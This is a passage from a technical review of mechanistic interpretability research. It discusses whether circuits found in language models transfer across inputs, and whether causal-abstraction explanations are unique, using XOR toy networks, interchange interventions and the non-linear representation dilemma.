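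A search can also return different circuits that all work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one range also gave different circuits. These results are evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens, which many researchers would have inferred from the different edges.

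This result would mean little if the tests couldn't detect separate mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these transformers, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the researchers' procedure then found differences in both the circuits' edges and what the circuits could do. They also found that the usual way of testing circuits can hide such differences. Keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected, can raise the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

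Different edges in two circuits are therefore weak evidence that the circuits implement different mechanisms. Running each circuit on the other's inputs is a much better test, and it is the main strength of the 136 comparisons.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If one task can involve several mechanisms, sorting the prompts before searching for circuits makes sense. Rai and colleagues score all the edges on each prompt and record the smallest set that makes up 99% of the total score. They compress this record to 20 numbers per prompt and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts with similar numbers. They then find a circuit for each group with an ordinary search.

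Without task labels, the method sorted a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts for GPT-2 small into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all the indirect-object prompts, and vice versa. When Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts at random, every resulting circuit worked about equally well on both tasks.

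Separating variants of one task was harder. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, 87 to 100% of the prompts ended up in groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. But differences in wording could change the edge scores, and so separate the groups, even if the mechanism stayed the same. Stronger evidence would be that the groups' circuits work on different variants. They clearly did for four of the seven pairs and weakly for a fifth, while circuits from random groups did for two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, even though Rai and colleagues had set the number of groups to match the number of variants. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, and the results don't justify a stronger claim.

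### Retrieval by position

The existing explanation of entity binding was that a language model, given a list of people and the things they love, works out the position of the relevant pair, such as second in the list, and then retrieves the answer from that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports that this explanation fits well when the list contains two or three groups. Earlier tests had found that it fits less well with seven. The paper tests the explanation with twenty groups and compares it with two alternatives.

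In a lexical mechanism, the model carries forward the name in the question and looks for whatever goes with that name. In a reflexive mechanism, an earlier step has identified the answer, and the model carries forward a pointer to it. The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer of this kind can only pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. When it reads "Tim loves tea", it can't add information about tea to the token "Tim", so it can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name marked with "tea".

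Most simple experiments can't distinguish these mechanisms. If a researcher keeps the list fixed and patches in activations from a question about Joe, all three predict that the model will answer with the thing Joe loves. So Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the list as well.

| | Original prompt | Donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
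| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They took the activations at the last token of the donor prompt, from a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied them into the run on the original prompt. Each mechanism then predicts a different output.

| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Predicted output |
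|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

The reflexive mechanism predicts the output "pie", but the output would also be "pie" if the patch simply carried over the donor's finished answer. To separate these explanations, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the donor prompt an answer that doesn't occur in the original prompt, such as "cod". If the patch carried the finished answer, the model should still output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the original prompt. The model did not output the donor's answer. It did output that answer when they patched one layer later, after retrieval, so the model has no general tendency to avoid words missing from the prompt.

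In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the output when the patch pointed to the beginning or end of a list of twenty groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the outputs. Many of the other outputs came from groups near the predicted position, which suggests that the positional signal was imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and had more influence in the middle. Which of the two dominated depended on whether the question asked about the last or the first item in a group. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

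They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\bigr) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, while the other two terms each raise the score of a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights and the width to patching results, then compared the predicted probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations. The table gives the similarity between the two, where 1 means identical distributions. The ranges cover questions about the first, middle and last item in a group.

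| Account of the output | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Positional mechanism, always choosing one exact group | 0.42–0.46 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 |
| Positional mechanism with a bell curve | 0.69–0.84 |
| All three mechanisms, with an exact position | 0.85–0.86 |
| All three mechanisms, with a bell curve | 0.94–0.96 |

The combined formula reaches about 95% agreement, but this measures how closely average probability distributions match, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts correctly. The score of about 0.44 also understates the older account, because allowing the positional mechanism to be imprecise closes much of the gap without the other two mechanisms. Still, the final increase from 0.69–0.84 to 0.94–0.96 requires at least one of them, and the patching experiment shows their effects directly.

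The older explanation was correct for short lists but did not apply as broadly as proposed. The new one has limits too. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the pattern was stable at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional information had almost disappeared for most of the first half of the list.

These findings don't fully explain the failed transfers between box positions. If the model relies mainly on position at both ends of a list and on other mechanisms in the middle, the circuits for the first and eighth boxes should resemble each other. But Rai and colleagues found that these circuits overlapped less than those for neighbouring positions. Both studies may still be right, because they used lists of different lengths and because knowing which edges are in a circuit doesn't show what information they carry. In both, no single simple account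 covers every position.

### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

A circuit can also fail a test on new inputs by performing better than its explanation predicts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26-head indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat the recipient's name. They added "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink and, in a harder version, also added "Mary sat on a bench". The algorithm proposed to explain the circuit gives no answer for such prompts, and Wang and colleagues had tried similar ones only on the full network.

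| Mentions of the recipient | Logit difference, full network | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full network became less certain, but the circuit hardly changed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, the Duplicate Token heads receive information about repetition only from the second mention of the giver's name. The ablation replaces any information about the recipient's second mention with averages, so the circuit always suppresses the giver, which happens to be correct. In the full network, some of the heads involved attend about equally to both repeated names.

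Nainani and colleagues repaired the circuit by adding ten edges that carry information from the recipient's second mention, and ten more for the third. This brought the logit differences down to 1.62 and 0.97, or 77% and 79% of the network's. The faithful versions for the new prompts had the same 26 heads as the original circuit and shared 92% and 85% of their edges with it.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads. They built the new versions by extending the old one, which favours a large overlap, but a fresh search also picked out the same Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads. However, the original circuit was not faithful on the new prompts, so the explanation had largely the right components but an incomplete account of what they do. The network does better when the recipient's name comes first, which suggests that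 its choice between two repeated names may depend partly on a Previous Token head that attends mostly to whichever name came first.

Franco and colleagues trace a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run, so they avoid both the averages and the need to decide in advance which prompts belong together. For every head that matters to the answer, they look for the signals from earlier components that make it attend to a particular token. They remove the strongest signals until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

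This is how Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two groups by name order. Such a grouping alone has the same weakness as other comparisons of edges, but the evidence is stronger here because the signals reaching the late name-moving head pointed in partly opposite directions for the two orders. They also traced prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Many heads were the same across languages, but some of the signals between them differed. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and genetic distance was 0.88, though four languages give only six pairs.

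### Two results on subject-verb agreement

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about subject-verb agreement, the task of continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher searched for a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can write a sentence in countless ways.

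A few months later, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) described a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B. Ten neurons process the subject's number, the head carries that information to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons adjust the scores of the verbs. The researchers built the circuit using only sentences like the one about the keys, where a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, and then tested it on other kinds of sentences.

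| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| With a prepositional phrase | 78% | 83% |
| With a subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| With an object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| With nothing in between | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with nouns and verbs that the researchers hadn't used to find it, but it failed on templates with an added adverb. Activations from sentences with nothing between the noun and the verb had only a weak effect when patched into other kinds of sentences.

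The studies used different models, and Pythia-1B is about eight times the size of GPT-2 small. The model family alone can't explain the disagreement, because Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M. Size might matter, but neither study tests this.

The search methods also differ. Wu and colleagues ran a new search for every prompt, and single-prompt searches can be erratic. But erratic searches would lower the overlap everywhere, so they can't explain why circuits overlapped well within a template group. Yao and colleagues searched one template using 400 pairs of sentences, removed unnecessary neurons by hand, and tested the resulting circuit on the other templates. They did not run new searches on those templates.

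The largest difference is probably in what they measured. Wu and colleagues compared lists of edges. If two circuits of 800 edges each have 20 in common, their Jaccard overlap is $20/1580$, or 1.3%, which looks like nothing. Those 20 edges could still carry the subject's number in both. Yao and colleagues measured effects on the verb instead, and their sufficiency test left the rest of the network running. If $G$ is the average preference for the correct verb in the original sentence, measured in log probability, then

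$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{donor}}}.$$

The donor sentence has a subject of the opposite number, so for the prepositional phrases the values are $3.48$ without a patch and $-3.48$ for the donor. Patching the circuit alone gives $-2.29$, which is $(3.48+2.29)/6.96$, or 83%, of the way from the unpatched value to the donor's. This shows the circuit controls most of the choice between singular and plural. It doesn't show that the 18 neurons and one head could do the task if everything else were ablated. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is complete, and they mention another head that also carries agreement information.

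The same model could therefore contain both a small common pathway for number and many edges that depend on the template. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar when they extended their work to agreement. In all five Pythia models, circuits for words of different frequency had different edges but transferred broadly, and a common core accounted for nearly all of their accuracy. Because they varied the words but not the template, this result supports the explanation but does not establish it.

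It doesn't easily cover one case. Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt into the processing of another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. A single case can't show how often this happens. The natural next experiments are to run the circuits from each of their two template groups on the other, and to look in GPT-2 small for a small pathway like the one in Pythia-1B.

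Yao and colleagues also followed their circuit through training. After 2,000 steps, Pythia-1B handled 99% of the test pairs correctly, and two heads in its last layer carried the subject's number. By step 18,000, a different head two layers earlier had become the most important. It remained so until the end of training, when the model still handled 95% of the pairs correctly.

### Problems that the model gets wrong

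In most of these studies, the model could do the task on the new inputs, and the researchers asked how it did so. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied input changes that often make the model fail. They gave 13 language models the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

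For each model and format, the researchers identified the 1% of MLP units that most influenced the choice between an answer to a sum such as 44 + 22 and an answer to 44 − 22. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because a model that answers incorrectly may not use the units that would favour the correct answer. The average Jaccard overlap with the units for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. These values are low, but two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.005.

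Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English ($r = 0.75$) and Spanish ($r = 0.58$). With only 13 models, the Italian correlation of 0.47 could easily be due to chance. Each model usually used the units for digits more on problems it solved than on those it failed, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 in the three languages. The method predicts failure better than success, because a model that hardly used these units on a problem was almost always wrong, while one that did use them was more likely, but not certain, to be right.

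Part of this information is available without looking inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, use of the digit units explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness for English, and the model's uncertainty about its next token explained 11.9%. For Spanish, the units explained 5.3% and uncertainty explained 20.4%. The units added information beyond this uncertainty in all three languages, and they predicted correctness at least as well as probes trained on labelled problems.

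Here a circuit's failure to transfer is a finding about the model. The account of how it adds digits may be sound, but the model doesn't apply that method to numbers written as Italian words. De Varda and colleagues confirmed by patching that the units' causal involvement predicts whether the model solves a problem, but they did not work out what the units compute. If the model misreads "quarantaquattro", it has no correct number to pass to these units, so their low use could result from an error before the arithmetic began.

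## Uniqueness: rival explanations that pass the same tests

Two different explanations can both be faithful, complete and accurate in every environment researchers have tried. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to mechanistic explanations, which are identifiable if only one of them meets the chosen criteria. Two explanations that meet the criteria may still be compatible, since one may be a more detailed version of the other. They are incompatible if they predict different results for some experiment, even if nobody has run it.

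A network with two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, is enough to show this. It computes the XOR of two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, and an output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| Inputs | $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ | $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit $h_1$ is above zero if at least one input is 1, so we can read it as OR. $h_2$ is above zero only if both inputs are 1, so we can read it as AND. One explanation is that the network answers 1 if OR is true and AND is false. Another is that it answers 1 if OR and AND differ. Both explanations are correct for all four inputs, because AND is never true when OR is false.

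An intervention can create the missing combination. If we copy $h_2$ from a run on (1,1) into a run on (0,0), OR is false and AND is true. The explanation that compares the two units predicts 1. The network computes $0 - 2 = -2$ and answers 0, so this explanation is wrong.

### Scoring an algorithm by interchange interventions

Activation patching of this kind is also called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory behind it, causal abstraction, as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations and letting the network finish gives the same answer as changing the corresponding variable and letting the algorithm finish.

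The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). Each trial patches a part $h$ from a run on a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$, and does the same with the algorithm's variable $v$:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,N(b;\, h \leftarrow h(s)) = A(b;\, v \leftarrow v(s))\,\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the network's answer, $A$ is the algorithm's, and $n$ is the number of trials. The XOR network allows 16 pairs of base and source for each of its two units, or 32 trials. "OR but not AND" predicts all 32 answers, for an IIA of 100%. "OR and AND differ" is the wrong algorithm, but it predicts 30 answers, for an IIA of 94%, because it fails only when the intervention leaves OR false and AND true.

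A variable may also be spread over several units. Researchers then use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with values from the source run, convert everything back into activations and run the rest of the network. For the XOR network, suppose the new coordinates are $z_1 = h_1 - 2h_2$ and $z_2 = h_2$. The output equals $z_1$, so replacing $z_1$ always produces the source's answer. A third explanation, that the hidden layer already holds the finished answer, therefore also gets an IIA of 100%.

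This third explanation doesn't contradict "OR but not AND". Each correctly predicts what happens when we change the quantities it mentions, and they describe the same layer in different coordinates. But they differ on which step the network has reached by this layer.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that can pass the same tests for a multilayer perceptron that computes XOR, a network small enough for them to check every candidate. They searched in both of the orders that researchers use.

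In the "where-then-what" approach, researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways consistent with its activations, which gives about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

In the "what-then-where" approach, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that gave perfect results in interchange interventions, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

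Some of the explanations in such a count may not really disagree. If we label a unit's low activation 1 and its high activation 0, rather than the reverse, OR becomes NOR, and a matching change to the next gate leaves all predictions the same. The count is best taken as evidence that the criteria don't select one explanation, not as a measure of how many of the surviving explanations conflict.

Wrong explanations also pass tests on XOR unusually easily, because it has only four possible inputs. A random Boolean function of two bits has a 1 in 16 chance of matching XOR on all four. If a network computes two such functions and an explanation has to match both, the chance falls to 1 in 256. Explanations aren't random functions, but this is a reason to expect fewer rival explanations to pass when a network computes more functions or the functions have more possible inputs.

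Larger networks have the opposite effect. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary of results from Méloux and colleagues, the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with model size. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ subsets of units, so each extra unit doubles the number of candidates. We can't tell from the XOR network which effect is stronger in a language model, which has far more candidates but also thousands of prompts that can rule them out.

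### Rival circuits in language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines this question in pretrained language models from three families, using questions in ordinary language. Its experiments start with a group of neurons that a researcher might report as responsible for an answer, then test every subset of it. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

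One likely reason is that an unsure model has only a small gap between its top answers, so many different edits can close it. If so, some of these alternatives reflect a close decision more than duplicate mechanisms. The search is also exhaustive only within the reported group, so it misses any alternatives elsewhere in the network. The paper also reports that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons", so a claim of uniqueness for those neurons would depend on the kind of ablation.

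Two other studies from 2026 disagree about how much the choice of circuit matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits for common and rare tokens that had different edges but could largely replace each other. They suggest that a search picks one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones, which would make non-uniqueness fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found through different but reasonable analysis choices, and reports that they are not functionally interchangeable.

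Both can be right, because they changed different things. Changing token frequencies doesn't change the question or the method, whereas changing how something is measured can change what counts as part of the circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* is about explanations submitted as evidence, and its result is much more worrying there, because two competent analysts could submit circuits for the same behaviour that do different things, and neither submission would show that the other exists.

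### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction puts almost no limit on the choice of algorithm if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, and with interventions that use values from runs on other inputs, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

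- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a place, with at least one unit in each layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

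The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm. Each input produces distinct activations in a layer, so a sufficiently complex map can recover the input from them. It can then compute any variable of any algorithm and store the result in its own coordinate, using a spare coordinate to keep track of the rest. After the researcher swaps a variable, the inverse map can convert the altered coordinates back into activations that make the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

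The small XOR network shows why the second assumption matters. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical hidden activations, so no map can recover $x_1$ from that layer. An algorithm that stores $x_1$ there therefore can't be aligned with this network.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely preserve the input in this sense, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in language models, whose final layer may be too narrow to produce every combination of scores. But the assumptions are mild enough for the theorem to be a serious problem, because if a perfect map exists for the right algorithm and for every rival, its existence is no evidence for any of them.

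### Perfect scores without a working model

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. Identity maps use the units as they are, linear maps rotate the activations, and non-linear maps pass the activations through an invertible neural network.

In one task, a network with three hidden layers of 16 units receives four vectors and outputs whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. For an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, linear maps gave a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the early layers and a much lower one in the third. This pattern, which seems to show where the network holds the equalities, disappeared with non-linear maps, which gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even in networks with random weights, compared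 with about 50% for guessing.

They also used the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The candidate algorithm records the order of the names in a single variable and uses it to pick the first or second name. With a non-linear map in the middle layer, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. An untrained model has learned nothing about names or English, so the algorithm can't be how it does the task. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn the task, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm after training, though less accurately.

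The 100% score is less impressive than it looks, because it compares only the two names in the sentence. The map has to recover one bit about the sentence and then find activations that make one name more likely than the other. Even so, the result shows that perfect IIA is not enough to establish that a network runs an algorithm. These results also go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

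### Why the maps work on new data

The kind of map used in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to work on inputs outside its training data. Yet the high scores were measured on unseen test data, and Sutter and colleagues leave open why they were high.

A further experiment partly explains this. In the main test, the sentences were new but could contain names from the maps' training sentences. When the test used entirely different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. In the untrained model, the non-linear map had probably learned how to make the model favour particular names, which doesn't help with new names.

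Memorising names can't explain the result on the equality task, where the inputs are vectors of random numbers. More plausibly, the map learned to test for equality. It had 1.28 million training examples, the activations still contained the input vectors, and a rule for comparing two vectors also works on new ones. If so, testing on held-out data would detect a map that had memorised its examples, but not one that had learned to do the network's task itself.

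An algorithm that merely stores the first vector gave the opposite result. Every kind of map scored about 50% on it, even though a perfect map exists according to the theorem. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with the full set it couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. In practice, an alignment is therefore limited partly by what the map can learn, so a low IIA may reflect the map as much as the network.

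### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks represent variables in linear subspaces. A rotation can't test two vectors for equality, so it leaves much more of the computation to the network.

Sutter and colleagues ran a good test of this reply by training networks to use a known algorithm. Two algorithms give the same answers on the task, which combines three yes-or-no conditions $a$, $b$ and $c$. One computes "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$", then joins the results with OR. The other computes "$a$ or $c$", then joins the result to $b$ with AND.

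| Algorithm trained into the network | IIA of that algorithm, linear map | IIA of the rival, linear map | IIA of either, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | About 100% | About 75% | Close to 100% |
| One OR, then AND | About 100% | About 65% | Close to 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two candidates. The test favoured linear maps, though, because training forced each variable into its own set of units. A network trained in the ordinary way may arrange its variables differently.

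Some networks do seem to use non-linear arrangements. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store sequences this way. Other well-known examples are weaker evidence. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can isolate that plane even though no single direction in it represents the day.

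Linear maps don't guarantee uniqueness either. A linear change of coordinates in the XOR network produced a second explanation with a perfect score. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found inside an MLP were also linear. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of a task.

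*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations more strictly, requiring the maps between activations and outputs to be linear and never lengthen a vector. Such a map can't amplify a direction in which the activations barely vary, as ordinary regression did with the birth-year probes. Even with this condition, the paper treats the alignment between a network and an algorithm as one of several possible alignments.

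*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions "does not say where each high-level variable is represented". An exact match also holds under any invertible rewriting of the network's variables, so it doesn't determine which way of writing them is right. As a remedy, the paper examines requiring a separate block for each variable of the algorithm, with everything else in a leftover block. This makes the claim about location explicit, but a researcher who learns the blocks still has to show that they are the right ones, and a flexible enough map can create blocks that weren't there before.

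### Charging for complexity

Another reply is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results support this idea. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the indirect-object task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had almost perfect IIA at every stage, even before training, so its IIA didn't show what the model had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the simplest map that works therefore gives some information about what the model has learned.

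It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a linear map scores 85% for one algorithm and a small non-linear map scores 98% for another, the theory of causal abstraction has no rule for choosing between them. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never settled. They call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma, because linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't use.

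Comparisons partly solve this problem. A researcher can apply one family of maps, with the same size and training data, to the trained network, an untrained copy and a rival algorithm. The map's contribution should then be similar in each case, so only the difference between the scores counts as evidence. The experiment with new names is a good example, because the trained network passed and the untrained one failed.

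### Simplicity and agreement between methods

Preferring the simpler explanation often doesn't settle which rival is right. "OR but not AND" and "OR and AND differ" are about equally simple, and only an experiment shows that the second is wrong. Training also doesn't reward a network for using the shortest algorithm. The simplest account of how GPT-2 small picks a name leaves out its backup heads. Simplicity is a more useful criterion if we apply it to the map from activations to the algorithm's steps as well as to the algorithm, since a three-step explanation isn't simple if we need an eight-layer network to find those steps in the activations.

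*Evaluating Explanations* draws on four perspectives from the philosophy of science and recommends judging an explanation by several virtues at once. Agreement between methods can rule out many rivals, but only if the methods would fail for different reasons. Eftekharizadeh argues that for each of the usual kinds of evidence, a more ordinary explanation would produce the same number. For example, a large share of a model's sensitivity to a cue may run through a few components because those components affect almost everything. The proposed control is a comparison set of components from the same layer, matched for kind and general importance.

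A component that carries a great deal of information could do well on several tests at once. Copying its activations into another run would change the output, and a probe might read the cue from it. These results would share a cause, so together they would be little stronger evidence than one alone. Adding another method of the same kind helps less than adding the right control to the first.

### Whether uniqueness matters

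Some researchers don't think an explanation needs to be unique. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge methods by performance on those tasks. On this view, two explanations that predict and control a network equally well are equally good. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's outputs for its four inputs can use any of the three explanations, including the wrong one.

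Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to SAE probes that fail on unfamiliar data. A pragmatist could correctly answer that these methods failed a practical test, but the test came too late to be useful. Similarly, the wrong explanation of the XOR network is harmless until someone edits $h_2$, and editing a network is one of the main reasons to explain it.

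The two positions overlap, because Joshi and colleagues don't demand a unique explanation for every purpose. They suggest that a binary classifier needs only a representation that is correct up to rotating, stretching and shifting it, since these changes leave two classes separable. Steering may require only finding the subspace that holds a concept, without knowing what each direction in it means. Editing one item of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. A pragmatist can accept all of this and still ask which differences between explanations would affect the task.

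Realists want to know what the network actually does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of its computations over learned representations. They call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a given data distribution.

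This definition captures something that behavioural scores don't measure. However, the steps of an explanation are things like "OR is true", while activations are lists of numbers, so we need a map to compare them. If any map is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies again. The definition describes what realists are looking for, but it can't be used to select an explanation until someone has settled which maps are allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also only conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise.

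The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives the realist's complaint in its simplest form. In its example, a model's two inputs are always equal, like the content bit and the cue bit, but only one affects the output. An abstraction that attributes the output to the other input still passes the formal test. One commenter proposed adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The post's author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct but wouldn't make it a good account of the mechanism.

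Both have a point. With the condition attached, a user knows when to stop trusting the explanation, which is all a pragmatist needs. But the explanation is still wrong about which input the model uses. Running the model on unequal inputs, where researchers can, is better than arguing about whether the difference matters. The dispute is substantive only for explanations that no feasible experiment can distinguish.

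### Stating what an experiment can distinguish

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could calculate it exactly, such as the average change in refusals after a certain edit. The intervention class is the set of changes researchers may make to the network. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the resulting evidence can't distinguish. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for every explanation in a class and a different value for other classes, so we can learn the class by measuring it, but not which explanation in the class is correct.

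They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. In the XOR network, running the four inputs doesn't distinguish the three explanations. Patching single units separates "OR and AND differ" from the other two. Further interventions won't separate those two, because they describe the same computation.

It can be unclear what quantity even a standard method estimates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching estimates the effect that passes through the patched component plus interactions with other components. Suppose two heads $a$ and $b$ are each on (1) or off (0), and the output is $a + b + ab$. If both are on, switching $a$ off lowers the output from 3 to 1, an effect of 2. If both are off, switching $a$ on raises the output from 0 to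 1, an effect of 1. The two effects differ because the $ab$ term contributes only when both heads are on. "The effect of head $a$" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says which experiment produced it.

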